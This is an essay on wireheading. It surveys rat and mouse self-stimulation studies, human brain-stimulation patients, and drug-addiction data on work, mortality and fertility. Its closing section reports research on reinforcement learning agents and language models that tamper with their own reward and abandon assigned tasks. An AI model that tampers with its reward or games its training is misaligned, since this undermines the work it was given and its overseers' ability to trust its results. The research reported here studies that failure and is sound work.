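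Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured how often rats stepped on a pedal to stimulate their own brains. Each step delivered at most half a second of current and nothing else. Without current, a rat stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it had to stand there to look out of the box, and five times an hour or less after that. Rewarding current raised the rate to 200 an hour or more, depending on where the electrode was.

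| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger and thirst | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

In an early experiment with 76 electrodes placed more or less at random, rats sought stimulation at 36 sites, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the other 29.

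Olds at first suspected that the rats might be pressing out of some compulsion peculiar to a small box, so he made them run a maze for the current. Their average time on the first run of the day fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They made these later runs before receiving any stimulation that day, so they must have been acting on memory. Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever, enduring far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

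When Olds let rats press for stimulation around the clock, those with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One of them pressed 1,000 times an hour when limited to one hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it could press all day. Pearce writes that stimulation of the pleasure centres never loses its appeal, which fits the first group of rats but not the second.

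### Why some rats starved

The starving rats come from experiments such as the one in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (Routtenberg and Lindy, 1965). Hungry rats could eat only during one short session a day, when pressing one lever gave them food and pressing another gave them brain stimulation. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the stimulation and starved.

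Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, ran a similar test with both food and water. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats and dropped six that pressed too little. The other 16 had only half an hour a day in which they could get water, and they could spend it pressing for water or for stimulation. Eight almost entirely neglected the water for four days in a row. After two weeks of rest, the same eight neglected food in the same way, while the other eight continued to eat and drink. Seven of the neglectful rats had electrodes directly in the medial forebrain bundle, a cable of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and the eighth had one in the area where the bundle's fibres converge. None of the other rats had an electrode in the bundle. The neglectful rats had also pressed faster from the start, so the experiment can't show whether they neglected food and water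 because of where the electrodes were or because the stimulation was more rewarding.

Rossi and Stutz had recorded the exact pattern of each rat's pressing. In a later phase, they switched off the stimulation lever and played the same pattern of pulses back into the rat's brain while it could press for water or food. The rats ate and drank about as much as they did without stimulation, so the current evidently had not removed their hunger or thirst. The rats had neglected food earlier because they were busy pressing for something they preferred.

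This result is helpful for designing a happy worker because it suggests that reward that arrives without effort may compete much less with other activities. It is also the closest animal counterpart to Ring and Orseau's agent that fixes its reward at the maximum and still acts on the world. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, and a rat may enjoy an unexpected pulse less than one it has pressed for.

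In *Continuous Opportunity for Reinforcing Brain Stimulation* (1964), Valenstein and Beer gave rats constant access to food, water and a stimulation lever for weeks. The rats pressed the lever a great deal, but they also slept and ate enough to maintain their weight. Valenstein and Beer had reported two years earlier that thirsty rats would choose stimulation over water, so they had no special reason to play down its power.

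The schedule matters because it determines how much time a rat has left to eat. Suppose a rat spends 90 per cent of its available time pressing. If the lever and food are available all day, it has 2.4 hours left for eating and everything else. If they are available for only an hour a day, it has six minutes, so a preference that does little harm on the first schedule can kill the rat on the second. Even without an electrode, some rats given constant access to a running wheel but food for only a short period each day run so much and eat so little that they die unless someone removes them.

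Hunger may not make a rat leave the lever to eat in the short sessions either. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) found that rats would press a lever for stimulation at every site where it made them eat, and that depriving them of food often made them press much more. A rat that skips a meal to keep pressing for stimulation at one of those sites may therefore want it more the next day.

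The story that every wired rat presses until it dies is therefore wrong. Turchin and Denkenberger repeat it in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018), though they add that experimenters often ended the tests before the rats died. They also cite Olds and Milner for rats that pressed for cocaine until they starved, but that experiment used electricity. The deaths in the story probably come from the short feeding sessions and from later drug experiments.

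Even so, the rats that stayed healthy with continuous access are only weak evidence that a wirehead could compete. Their food was always within reach, so they show only that a wirehead can look after itself when nothing is urgent. In the wild, a chance to eat or mate may last a few minutes, and in business a rival may take a customer who has to wait. Those conditions resemble the short sessions more than the long ones.

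### What a rat will pay

How much stimulation a rat seeks also depends on how many presses each reward takes. Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility* reviews experiments that raised this number. When rats could get food only by pressing, they pressed more as the number rose and ate nearly as much as before, but they cut back sharply when the reward was stimulation.

Suppose a rat earns 100 food pellets a day at 10 lever presses each, and the requirement rises to 40 presses. If the rat keeps eating nearly as much, it will make almost 4,000 presses a day instead of 1,000. A rat that was earning 100 pulses of brain stimulation at 10 presses each might earn only ten at 40 presses each. That would take 400 presses, so it would spend less time working for stimulation than it did before the increase.

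These results are hard to reconcile with an irresistible craving, as is the behaviour of a rat that Shizgal describes in a runway. A burst of stimulation at the start makes the rat frantic to reach the lever at the far end. If the experimenter disconnects the lever, within a few trials the rat responds to the same burst by lying down and yawning. Thirsty rats chose stimulation over water only if they had received some stimulation shortly beforehand. A wirehead might therefore be able to do some work if it could get through the first few minutes without stimulation.

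However, rats also seem to treat stimulation as a substitute for things they need. Shizgal cites an experiment by Green and Rachlin in which it substituted well for both food and water, although food and water are poor substitutes for each other. He suggests that stimulation signals that something valuable has arrived, but not what it is. If so, a thirsty rat could not tell that it had not received water, and its natural defence against neglecting one need while satisfying another would fail.

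Rats also value stimulation much less when it is delayed, as they do with food. In the earlier calculation, a patient wirehead did best by working first and pressing later. Rats are closer to an impatient wirehead, so their neglect of food is weak evidence of how a mind that plans years ahead would behave.

### Mice that carry on despite punishment

An electrode stimulates everything near its tip, including nerve fibres that have nothing to do with reward. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, used optogenetics, which is more precise. They made dopamine neurons in the mouse midbrain sensitive to light and ran an optical fibre to them, so that pressing a lever switched on a laser and made only those neurons fire.

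All the mice quickly learned to press. For 12 days they could have up to 80 laser stimulations in a two-hour session, and they came to use all 80 in less than an hour. The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a mild foot shock, set just strong enough to stop mice from working for sugar.

| Reward | Mice tested | Mice that carried on despite shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Laser stimulation of dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 |
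| Cocaine | 22 | 5 |
| Sugar solution | 13 | 0 |

Mice counted as carrying on if they gave up less than a fifth of their usual rewards. Of the other 11 laser mice, ten gave up more than four-fifths and one fell in between. Pascoli and colleagues suggest that direct stimulation of dopamine neurons may be much more addictive than any drug. If that is true of people, a good wire would threaten work more than the drugs that make many people lose their jobs and health. Still, about a third of the mice were able to stop.

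The mice that carried on were no less sensitive to pain than the others and had not worked harder for the laser beforehand, but they had a habit of pressing the lever again in the five seconds between earning a stimulation and receiving it. That habit appeared only after several sessions, so Pascoli and colleagues suspect that the tendency to carry on is partly acquired. They point out that the mice split into two groups even though they were genetically quite similar. This counts against the premise that self-stimulation passes to offspring.

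The split also had an identifiable cause in the brain. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps to weigh up choices, were more excitable in the mice that carried on. Fourteen of 16 mice withstood the shocks without treatment, but only five of the same 16 did when the researchers quietened this region with a drug. Pascoli (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, strengthened the connections from this region to the striatum, which helps to turn choices into habits. Mice that had stopped pressing became compulsive. Weakening the connections in compulsive mice had the opposite effect. An engineer could in principle build a mind that enjoys direct reward but can give it up when it causes harm, though changing a mouse from one kind to the other took brain surgery in these experiments.

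### Wanting without liking

None of this shows that the animals enjoyed the stimulation. Shizgal argues that the signal from the electrode can drive action without reaching awareness, and that it becomes pleasure only if the animal attends to it. A mouse that endures shocks to get laser stimulation may enjoy it, or may just be unable to stop pressing the lever.

Electrical stimulation of the brain can make rats want food without making them like it more. In *What Psychological Process Mediates Feeding Evoked by Electrical Stimulation of the Lateral Hypothalamus?* (1991), Berridge and Valenstein studied rats that ate eagerly whenever the current was on. If the current made food taste better, the rats should have licked their lips more when sugar solution ran into their mouths. They did not, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust, such as shaking their heads.

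In one experiment, brain stimulation made rats want something that hurt them. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The Central Amygdala Recruits Mesocorticolimbic Circuitry for Pursuit of Reward or Pain*, put a metal rod that gave electric shocks into the cage. Normal rats touched it once or twice and then kept away. Other rats received laser stimulation of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever they came near the rod. These rats kept going back to touch it, although it shocked them each time.

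Pearce's plan depends on increasing liking while keeping wanting broad and flexible. These experiments instead increased wanting, fixed it on one object and left liking unchanged. Pressing rates, which make up most of the evidence on wireheads, are therefore a poor measure of bliss. They may show what happens to a mind that craves stimulation, but they don't settle what would happen to one that was simply content.

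### Patients with a button

Unlike animals, people can describe what they feel. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, began implanting electrodes in patients in 1950 and went on to treat dozens, work that later drew severe ethical criticism. His paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) describes two patients who carried a box with three buttons, each connected to a different part of the brain.

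One patient had narcolepsy, which made him fall asleep without warning. He disliked one button so much that he wedged a hairpin under it. He pressed the button for the septal area often, sometimes frantically, and said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm that never came. It also kept him awake, and friends would press it for him if he fell asleep too fast to do it himself. Because the stimulation controlled his symptoms, he was able to work part-time as a nightclub entertainer, and he wore the device on the job.

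The second patient, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, even though another button gave him more pleasure. He kept pressing in the hope of recalling the memory, and was irritated that he never quite could. His behaviour looks much like the wanting without liking that experimenters later produced in rats.

Heath's team also studied a man who probably kept pressing just to be a cooperative subject. After the experimenters secretly turned the current off, he went on pressing at the same rate, up to 2,000 times, until they told him to stop. When they brought in a tray of food, he kept glancing at it but did not pause, although he had not eaten for seven hours. He said afterwards that he knew he could have stopped to eat. An observer who saw a rat behave this way might have concluded that it preferred stimulation to food.

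Another of Heath's patients, known as B-19, pressed the button up to 1,500 times in three hours and protested when the team took the device away. A few hours of use cannot show whether he would have neglected his life if he had kept the device.

One woman did keep her stimulator. Her doctors described her case in a 1986 report, which Turchin and Denkenberger quote at length. She had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and discovered that it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to make it stronger. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back each time. Over the last two years she also had attacks of anxiety and became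 almost completely inactive.

Her case is the clearest human example of direct reward crowding out everything else, though Turchin and Denkenberger consider it only partial because the electrode reached just part of the reward system. She was also in constant pain before she began stimulating herself. Pearce maintains that only depressed or otherwise deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. The reports can't show whether he is right, because everyone in them was ill.

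Deep brain stimulation is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and doctors have tried it for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patient usually receives a steady current, and a clinician sets its strength. *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a 33-year-old man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of the brain's dopamine neurons. He grew happier as his doctor raised the voltage, and at the highest setting the happiness became overwhelming. They settled on a moderate level. The next day he asked for a little more, to feel a bit happier over the coming weeks, but the doctor refused.

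The man asked for much less than the maximum, and he was thinking weeks ahead. He behaved more like the parents Pearce describes, who choose a cheerful temperament for their children, than like a rat at a lever. But he had to ask someone else to adjust the stimulation, while the woman with the dial could do it herself.

Later trials suggest that steady stimulation can make depressed people more active. In 2013, Schlaepfer and colleagues stimulated the medial forebrain bundle, where Rossi and Stutz's rats had preferred stimulation to food, in seven people whose depression had resisted other treatments. During surgery, the patients became noticeably more interested in doing things. Six improved substantially, most within days. These people started far below an ordinary mood, so the trial does not show that stimulation would make a contented person work harder.

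A newer design automates the timing of stimulation instead of leaving it to the doctor or patient. In *Closed-Loop Neuromodulation in an Individual with Treatment-Resistant Depression* (2021), Scangos and colleagues implanted a device that detected a pattern of brain activity associated with one woman's worst symptoms and delivered six seconds of stimulation when it appeared. They capped the total at 300 bursts, or half an hour, a day. Her depression went into remission within months. The device resembles a system that rewards work with pleasure in that someone other than the recipient decided when stimulation would occur, but she didn't have to work to receive it.

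### Rats that work for the pulse

Talwar and colleagues (2002) made rewarding stimulation depend on work in *Rat Navigation Guided by Remote Control*. They fitted five rats with small backpacks that received radio signals from a laptop up to 500 metres away. One brain electrode produced a feeling like a touch on the left whiskers, another did the same on the right, and a third delivered a reward by stimulating the medial forebrain bundle. Rats got a rewarding pulse for turning towards the touch and more for going forward.

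The operators steered the rats up ladders, along narrow ledges, down steep ramps and across brightly lit open ground, which rats normally avoid. The rats kept going for up to an hour at an average of 0.3 metres a second, or about a kilometre in an hour. They needed no food or water as a reward. The team proposed using such animals to search collapsed buildings.

Stimulation of the same bundle had led Rossi and Stutz's rats to ignore food and water. Those rats received a pulse every time they pressed a lever, whereas Talwar's operators gave a pulse only after the rat had gone where they wanted. Direct reward can therefore motivate a good deal of hard and unpleasant work, at least for an hour at a time and as long as the worker can't trigger the reward itself.

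## What drug addiction costs in work, health and children

Drug addiction is the closest natural case of wireheading. Very few people have ever had an electrode in the brain's reward system, but millions take drugs that act on it directly, and public records show whether they work, have children and die early. Those records can help show how much work and reproduction a population loses when some of its members can trigger their own reward.

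Addiction causes harm that pleasure alone would not. A heroin user needs bigger doses as tolerance builds, and falls ill if he misses one. He may spend the day raising money for the next dose, inject something contaminated, or lose his job after an arrest. Many users were also poor or unwell before they started. A safe, legal implant might avoid most of the harm addiction causes, so addicts' losses probably overstate those of a wirehead who had one.

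### Rats with a choice

In 1985, Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise of Concordia University reported an experiment in which 23 rats could inject themselves with as much of either heroin or cocaine as they liked, through a catheter in the jugular vein. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, 90 per cent of the cocaine rats died within a month, against 36 per cent of the heroin rats. The cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47 per cent of their body weight. The heroin rats groomed themselves, kept their weight and seemed healthy. Pearce is right that rats on heroin look after themselves better than rats on cocaine, but more than a third of them still died, probably from the drug itself, since they were not wasting away.

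Those rats had no other reward to work for. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010) gave 29 rats access to cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. When only one of the two was available and each reward took more and more presses to get, the rats would make about twice as many presses for a dose of cocaine as for a drink. When they had to choose, only five of the 29 preferred cocaine.

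The two results conflict because cocaine is a stimulant, so each dose makes a rat press more vigorously for the next. When Cantin and colleagues made other rats wait ten minutes after every reward, the rats worked about equally hard for cocaine and sweet water, and still chose the sweet water when they could have only one. As in the electrode experiments, the rate of pressing did not reliably show what the animals preferred.

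Most rats switched to cocaine if getting sweet water took enough extra lever presses. They chose the two about equally often when a drink took around eight times as many presses as a dose of cocaine. Past cocaine use made little difference to their preference. Among the rats that had taken the most, fewer than 15 per cent still preferred cocaine when they were hungry and offered real sugar.

*Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that rats preferred sugar, which feeds them, to cocaine. They also preferred saccharin to cocaine, but saccharin has no calories, so that result may mean only that rats prefer one false reward to another.

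Heroin is harder to give up than cocaine. In *Extended heroin access increases heroin choices over a potent nondrug alternative* (2013), the proportion of rats that preferred heroin to sweet water rose from 11 per cent to 51 per cent among those that had taken the most heroin. Rats with an alternative chose the drug more often when it was heroin than when it was cocaine, although cocaine killed more of the rats that had no alternative.

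Social contact can also compete with drugs. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) describes rats that stopped taking drugs when they could press a lever to spend time with another rat instead. This happened regardless of the drug or dose, even in rats that scored high on a measure of addiction. The effect was weaker when the social contact was delayed or came with a punishment. However, *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* found the opposite preference in a common laboratory strain.

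The effort and delay involved in getting other rewards matter a great deal to whether a wirehead could compete. *A Review of Behavioral Economic Manipulations Affecting Drug versus Nondrug Choice* (Kearns, 2025) describes rats that chose heroin on about 30 per cent of trials when heroin and saccharin each required one press, but on about 70 per cent when saccharin required 32. *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations* notes that delaying the other reward can also shift a rat's choice towards the drug. A job has both disadvantages, because a month's pay takes about 160 hours of effort and arrives at the end. The rats' resistance to drugs is therefore encouraging for a wirehead with pleasant distractions, but less so for one that has to do long, dull work to compete.

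### Lost work

Most population-level research on drugs and employment concerns opioids in the United States. Economists usually measure labour-force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one. Paquette (2017) reports an estimate by the Princeton economist Alan Krueger that the rise in painkiller prescriptions between 1999 and 2015 caused about 20 per cent of the fall in men's participation and 25 per cent of the fall in women's. The Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *The Economic Impact of the Opioid Epidemic* (2023) cites an estimate of 43 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women over the same years. The two figures for men differ too much for either to be reliable on its own.

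*Opioids and the labor market* (2022) compared places within the United States from 2006 to 2016. Where doctors prescribed 10 per cent more opioids, labor force participation was 0.53 percentage points lower among men of prime working age and 0.10 points lower among women. In a county with 10,000 such men, that means about 53 fewer men working or looking for work.

Comparisons like this can't show on their own that the drugs kept people from working. A man with a bad back may stop work because of the pain and also get a prescription for it. Someone else may start taking opioids after losing her job. *Prescription opioids and economic hardship in France* reports that earlier findings conflict on which causes which, and cites evidence that opioid use and deaths rise with unemployment in local manufacturing.

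A sudden cut in the supply of hydrocodone, then one of the most commonly prescribed opioids in the United States, provided a better test, because some areas had relied on it and others on different opioids. Marginal Revolution's *Opioids and labor market participation* (2019) quotes the results. Employment improved, relative to other areas, where prescribing fell most, mainly because more people joined the labour force. Local job losses can't easily explain this, so opioids probably do keep some people out of work. But the cut also affected patients who were drowsy rather than addicted, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of addiction.

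The damage may also last, or show up only in a crisis. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, labor-force participation in the United States fell by about 3 percentage points. Chiocchio, Greenwood and colleagues (2025) found in *Opioids and Post-COVID Labor-Force Participation* that it recovered more slowly in states that the opioid epidemic had hit harder. A one-standard-deviation increase in pre-pandemic opioid deaths, roughly the difference between a typical state and a fairly badly hit one, lowered participation afterwards by 0.9 percentage points. A lineage of wireheads might similarly keep up in ordinary years and fall behind after a shock.

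Addiction can harm one person's work more than these averages show. *Unemployment & opioid use disorder* found that, among unemployed people assessed by the German employment agency's doctors, those with opioid use disorder had a comparatively low ability to work. Many also had other mental disorders or used other drugs, so opioids were probably only part of the reason.

### Deaths

The World Health Organization's *Global status report on alcohol and health and treatment of substance use disorders* (2024) attributes about 2.6 million deaths in 2019 to alcohol and 600,000 to other psychoactive drugs. For the United States, Turchin and Denkenberger cite about 72,000 drug overdose deaths in 2017. Official counts were about 105,000 in 2023 and about 80,000 in 2024.

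Many of these deaths had little to do with how much pleasure the drugs gave. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that dealers mix fentanyl, a much stronger drug, into heroin, so users can't judge the dose. In a group of people in Vancouver who injected drugs, accidental poisoning and HIV were among the most common causes of death. *The impact of drug use patterns on mortality among polysubstance users* found that those who injected cocaine daily were more likely to die, even after allowing for age, housing and HIV, while those who injected heroin daily were not. Some other research has found that heroin is the deadliest illegal drug. A wirehead with a reliable implant would not face dirty needles or doses of unknown strength, though it could still die of neglect.

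Death in middle age also reduces work more than reproduction. Someone who dies from drinking at 55 loses a decade of earnings but has probably already had any children she was going to have.

### Children

If addicts have fewer children, natural selection could gradually remove inherited traits that make people prone to addiction. *Fecundity of Patients With Schizophrenia, Autism, Bipolar Disorder, Depression, Anorexia Nervosa* (Power, Kyaga and colleagues, 2013) measured how many children 2.3 million people born in Sweden between 1950 and 1970 had. Almost 56,000 of these people had a hospital diagnosis of substance abuse, most often of alcohol. They had 1.49 children on average, compared with 1.76 for everyone born in those years.

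Power and colleagues also counted the children of patients' brothers and sisters who didn't have the diagnosis but shared many of the patients' genes. *Mental Disorders and Having a First Child Among Young Adults* (Golovina, Niemi and colleagues, 2025) followed a younger generation, 1.2 million people born in Finland between 1980 and 1995. It included patients whom family doctors had treated.

| Compared with a value of 1 for the comparison group | Men | Women |
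|---|---|---|
| Number of children, people with substance abuse (Power and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Number of children, their unaffected siblings (Power and colleagues) | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Rate of having a first child, people with a substance use disorder (Golovina and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| The same rate, counting only births by age 25 (Golovina and colleagues) | 1.19 | 1.23 |

The siblings' extra children almost make up for the addicts having fewer. Power and colleagues estimate that the genes of people with substance abuse become only about 3 per cent rarer each generation. At that rate they would take about 23 generations, or nearly 700 years, to become half as common. If the siblings had no extra children and addiction passed unchanged from parent to child, addicts would have 15 per cent fewer children than other people, and their share of the population would halve in about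 four generations.

Power and colleagues don't know why the siblings have more children. The same genes may lead some people to addiction and others to larger families by making them take risks, including sexual ones. Or the siblings may have grown up in homes or neighbourhoods where people have more children, in which case genes may have nothing to do with it.

It is also unclear from the register figures whether addiction reduces fertility or people without children are freer to drink. *Fertility among Norwegian Women and Men with Mental Disorders* (Kravdal, Flatø and Torvik, 2025) raises this problem about research that compares lifetime diagnoses with lifetime numbers of children. *Evidence from Finland and Sweden on the relationship between early-life diseases* (Liu, Akimova and colleagues, 2023) largely avoided it by comparing pairs of brothers or pairs of sisters in which one had children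 and the other had none. The study counted only illnesses that began at least a year before the first child's birth, or before the same age in the childless sibling. The odds of a diagnosis of acute alcohol intoxication were 4.7 times as high for the childless brother as for the father, and 2.2 times as high for the childless sister as for the mother.

Golovina and colleagues also compared siblings and found that the gap in first births was, if anything, slightly wider than in the population as a whole, so family background can't explain it. People with mental disorders are less likely to live with a partner, which explains part of the gap. The gap shrank, especially for men, when the researchers took this into account.

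Even so, people with addictions do not always have fewer children. Young Finns with a substance use disorder were more likely than others to become parents by the age of 25. In four national surveys of American adults, people with alcohol use disorder had more children than people without it, according to *The association of Social Anxiety Disorder, Alcohol Use Disorder and reproduction*. Surveys include many mild cases that never reach a hospital, so part of the difference from Sweden may be that only severe addiction reduces the number of children people have.

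For selection to act, the tendency must also pass to children. Kendler, Abrahamsson and colleagues (2025), in *The familial aggregation and co-aggregation of drug use disorder*, examined the siblings of more than 100,000 Swedes with drug use disorder. The siblings' own risk of the disorder rose steeply among those born from 1965 onwards, as drug problems became more common in Sweden. A family's vulnerability, whether from genes or upbringing, evidently matters more when drugs are easy to find. Selection against wireheading might similarly be weak until the technology is cheap and common.

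### How many people stop

The case against wireheads is weaker if most of them eventually quit. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) uses a large American survey to estimate how long dependence lasts. Half of people dependent on cocaine recovered within about five years of becoming dependent, and half of those dependent on alcohol within about 14 years. The estimated lifetime chance of recovery was 99 per cent for cocaine and 91 per cent for alcohol.

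These figures are too optimistic, because a survey misses people who have died and most of those who are in prison or homeless. *A 33-Year Follow-up of Narcotics Addicts* (Hser et al., 2001) traced 581 men whom a Californian court programme had treated for heroin addiction in the 1960s and found that nearly half had died.

A change of surroundings can help addicts a great deal. About a fifth of American soldiers in Vietnam became addicted to narcotics, mostly heroin that was cheap and very pure. Robins (1993), in *Vietnam veterans' rapid recovery from heroin addiction*, reports that only 5 per cent of the addicted men relapsed in their first ten months at home and 12 per cent within three years. They had left behind the war, the easy supply and the people they took the drug with. A mind with an implant would carry its supply with it, so moving elsewhere would not cut it off.

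Addicts also have reasons to stop that a wirehead might lack, such as illness, debt, arrest and the fear of losing their children. Making direct reward safer removes much of the harm to work and health but also some of the pressure to quit, so it could raise or lower a wirehead's productivity.

### When the supply is steady and safe

Doctors have tested part of this by giving addicts their drug, or a substitute, under supervision. The usual substitute for heroin is methadone, a long-acting opioid that patients typically drink once a day. It prevents withdrawal without producing much of a high. Sordo and colleagues combined results from several countries in *Mortality risk during and after opioid substitution treatment* (2017). Patients died at a rate of 11 per 1,000 a year while taking methadone and 36 per 1,000 a year after leaving treatment. Those who leave may already be in more danger,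 which could explain part of this large difference.

Heroin-assisted treatment is closer to wireheading because patients get the drug they crave. They usually inject pharmaceutical heroin at a clinic two or three times a day while nurses watch. Switzerland began trials in 1994 with people for whom other treatments had failed. *Prescription of Narcotics for Heroin Addicts* (Uchtenhagen et al., 1999) reports that among patients who stayed for 18 months, the share with a permanent job rose from 14 to 32 per cent, and unemployment fell from 44 to 20 per cent.

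The Swiss trials had no comparison group for these figures, and patients who were doing badly may have dropped out. A German trial dealt with both problems by randomly assigning 1,015 patients to heroin or methadone. *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence* (Haasen et al., 2007) found that after a year health had improved in 80 per cent of the heroin group and 74 per cent of the methadone group. Illegal drug use had fallen in 69 per cent of the heroin group and 55 per cent of the methadone group. The heroin patients were therefore at least as healthy as those on methadone, the less pleasurable drug.

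The Swiss patients became more employable when they received a free daily supply of heroin, presumably because they no longer spent their days finding money and drugs. This suggests that the pleasure of heroin was not the main thing keeping them from working. But most of them still had no permanent job, and visiting a clinic several times a day makes it hard to hold a full-time one. The trials also compared the patients with their own lives as street addicts, not with people who had never taken heroin.

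The treatment works partly because a nurse decides the dose, so the patient can't take ten times as much on a bad day. Long-term users have also built up tolerance, so they may feel relief more than bliss. The results are good evidence for containment, in which a mind gets regular direct reward under someone else's control, but weaker evidence about a mind that sets its own dose.

A few addicted people have managed their own supply and worked hard for decades. William Halsted, one of the founding professors of Johns Hopkins Hospital, became addicted to cocaine in the 1880s while testing it as an anaesthetic, and the addiction nearly ended his career. He then became dependent on morphine, but went on to develop new operations and train a generation of American surgeons. His colleague William Osler wrote privately that Halsted could work comfortably on a daily dose. Halsted had money, status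 and pure drugs, so his case shows only that this is possible.

### Why evolution left people vulnerable

*Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (Nesse and Berridge, 1997) explains addiction as a mismatch between old brains and new drugs. A drug falsely signals a benefit to survival or reproduction, and because it also increases wanting, people may keep taking it long after they stop enjoying it. Nesse and Berridge emphasise that pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, are too recent for humans to have evolved a defence.

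They separately discuss drugs that block bad feelings. Anxiety and pain protect people from danger, so suppressing them can be harmful. But these defences work like smoke detectors, which go off for burnt toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. Most alarms are false, so blocking one is often safe. This helps Pearce's plan to remove suffering, provided that something else detects real dangers.

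In *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008) object that many drugs are not new. Plants evolved poisons such as nicotine, cocaine and morphine to stop animals from eating them, and animals evolved ways to detect and break down such poisons. A brain that evolved this way ought to find these substances repulsive, so calling them a false signal of benefit doesn't explain why people like them. The objection applies better to chewed leaves than to injected heroin, which is very recent.

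The mismatch account explains why drugs tempt people in general, but it explains less well why only some become addicted. Most of Cantin's rats gave up cocaine for sweet water, and most of the soldiers who had been addicted in Vietnam stayed off heroin at home. Something besides the false signal must explain why some can't stop.

Tomasik expects natural selection to dull the reward from common drugs, but on the Swedish figures this would take many centuries, because addiction only slightly reduces how many children families have. Laws and customs can respond much sooner. Turchin and Denkenberger observe that addictions have never caused a global catastrophe, because they either spread slowly enough for societies to react or affected only a small group. They mention that alcoholism in Russia has declined as people found alternatives such as games and social networks, much as the rats gave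 up cocaine when they had a sweet drink. They worry that a cheap method of stimulation that anyone could build at home might spread before societies could react.

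## Whether trained AI agents abandon tasks to reward themselves

Addiction is easier to study in software than in people because researchers can train the same agent with and without a way to reward itself, and harms such as arrest or contaminated heroin don't confound the results.

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes an early test of whether agents trained to play the video game Snake could become addicted. Eating a seed made the snake one square longer. Eating a "drug" immediately earned more points but made the snake four or eight squares longer, so it was more likely to run into itself and end the game. Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents trained in a version where it earned nothing. The evidence that they were addicted is weak, because they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds. By the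 paper's formula, a drug would have to earn more than 55 times as many points as a seed to guarantee addiction, and the strongest drug earned six times as many.

In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were easy to game. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own reward without being trained to. This showed that ordinary cheating could lead to tampering, but the study did not measure how much useful work models would abandon if they had a way to reward themselves directly.

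### An agent that can relieve its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving*, a November 2026 paper by Chase Metoyer of Northeastern University, tests this more directly. Its agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. The agent earns almost 1 point for a quick solution and nothing if it runs out of time.

Metoyer also gave the agent simulated needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each of these three needs starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, grows with every step, and falls when the agent meets it. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of its needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent earns reward when its drive falls and loses it when its drive rises. This kind of reward is meant to help the agent learn, because relieving the needs usually brings it closer to the goal.

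The agent can never earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt. Its total is its drive at the start minus its drive at the end. If the drive falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the agent earns 0.5. If the drive then climbs to 0.55, the agent loses 0.3, which it earns back by lowering the drive to 0.25 again. Its total is still 0.5. Some researchers have proposed capped rewards of this kind as a safer target for AI, since an agent gains little by pursuing them to extremes.

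Some of the agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero. This is reward tampering, because it changes the input to the reward program without the agent exploring, picking up or opening anything. Training produced an agent that reliably solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. All nine failures without the reset came from one group, in which the agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again. In a second task, which required finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball, none of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

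The agents did badly even by their own measure of reward, earning about 0.7. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75, while one that resets its needs once or twice and then finishes would have earned at least 1.46 on each of the 200 layouts Metoyer checked. Africa and Ting's proof that tampering beats working doesn't apply here, because the reset is worth little once the needs are low. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams don't predict the failure either, because they show what an ideal agent has reason to do, and an ideal agent would have finished the task.

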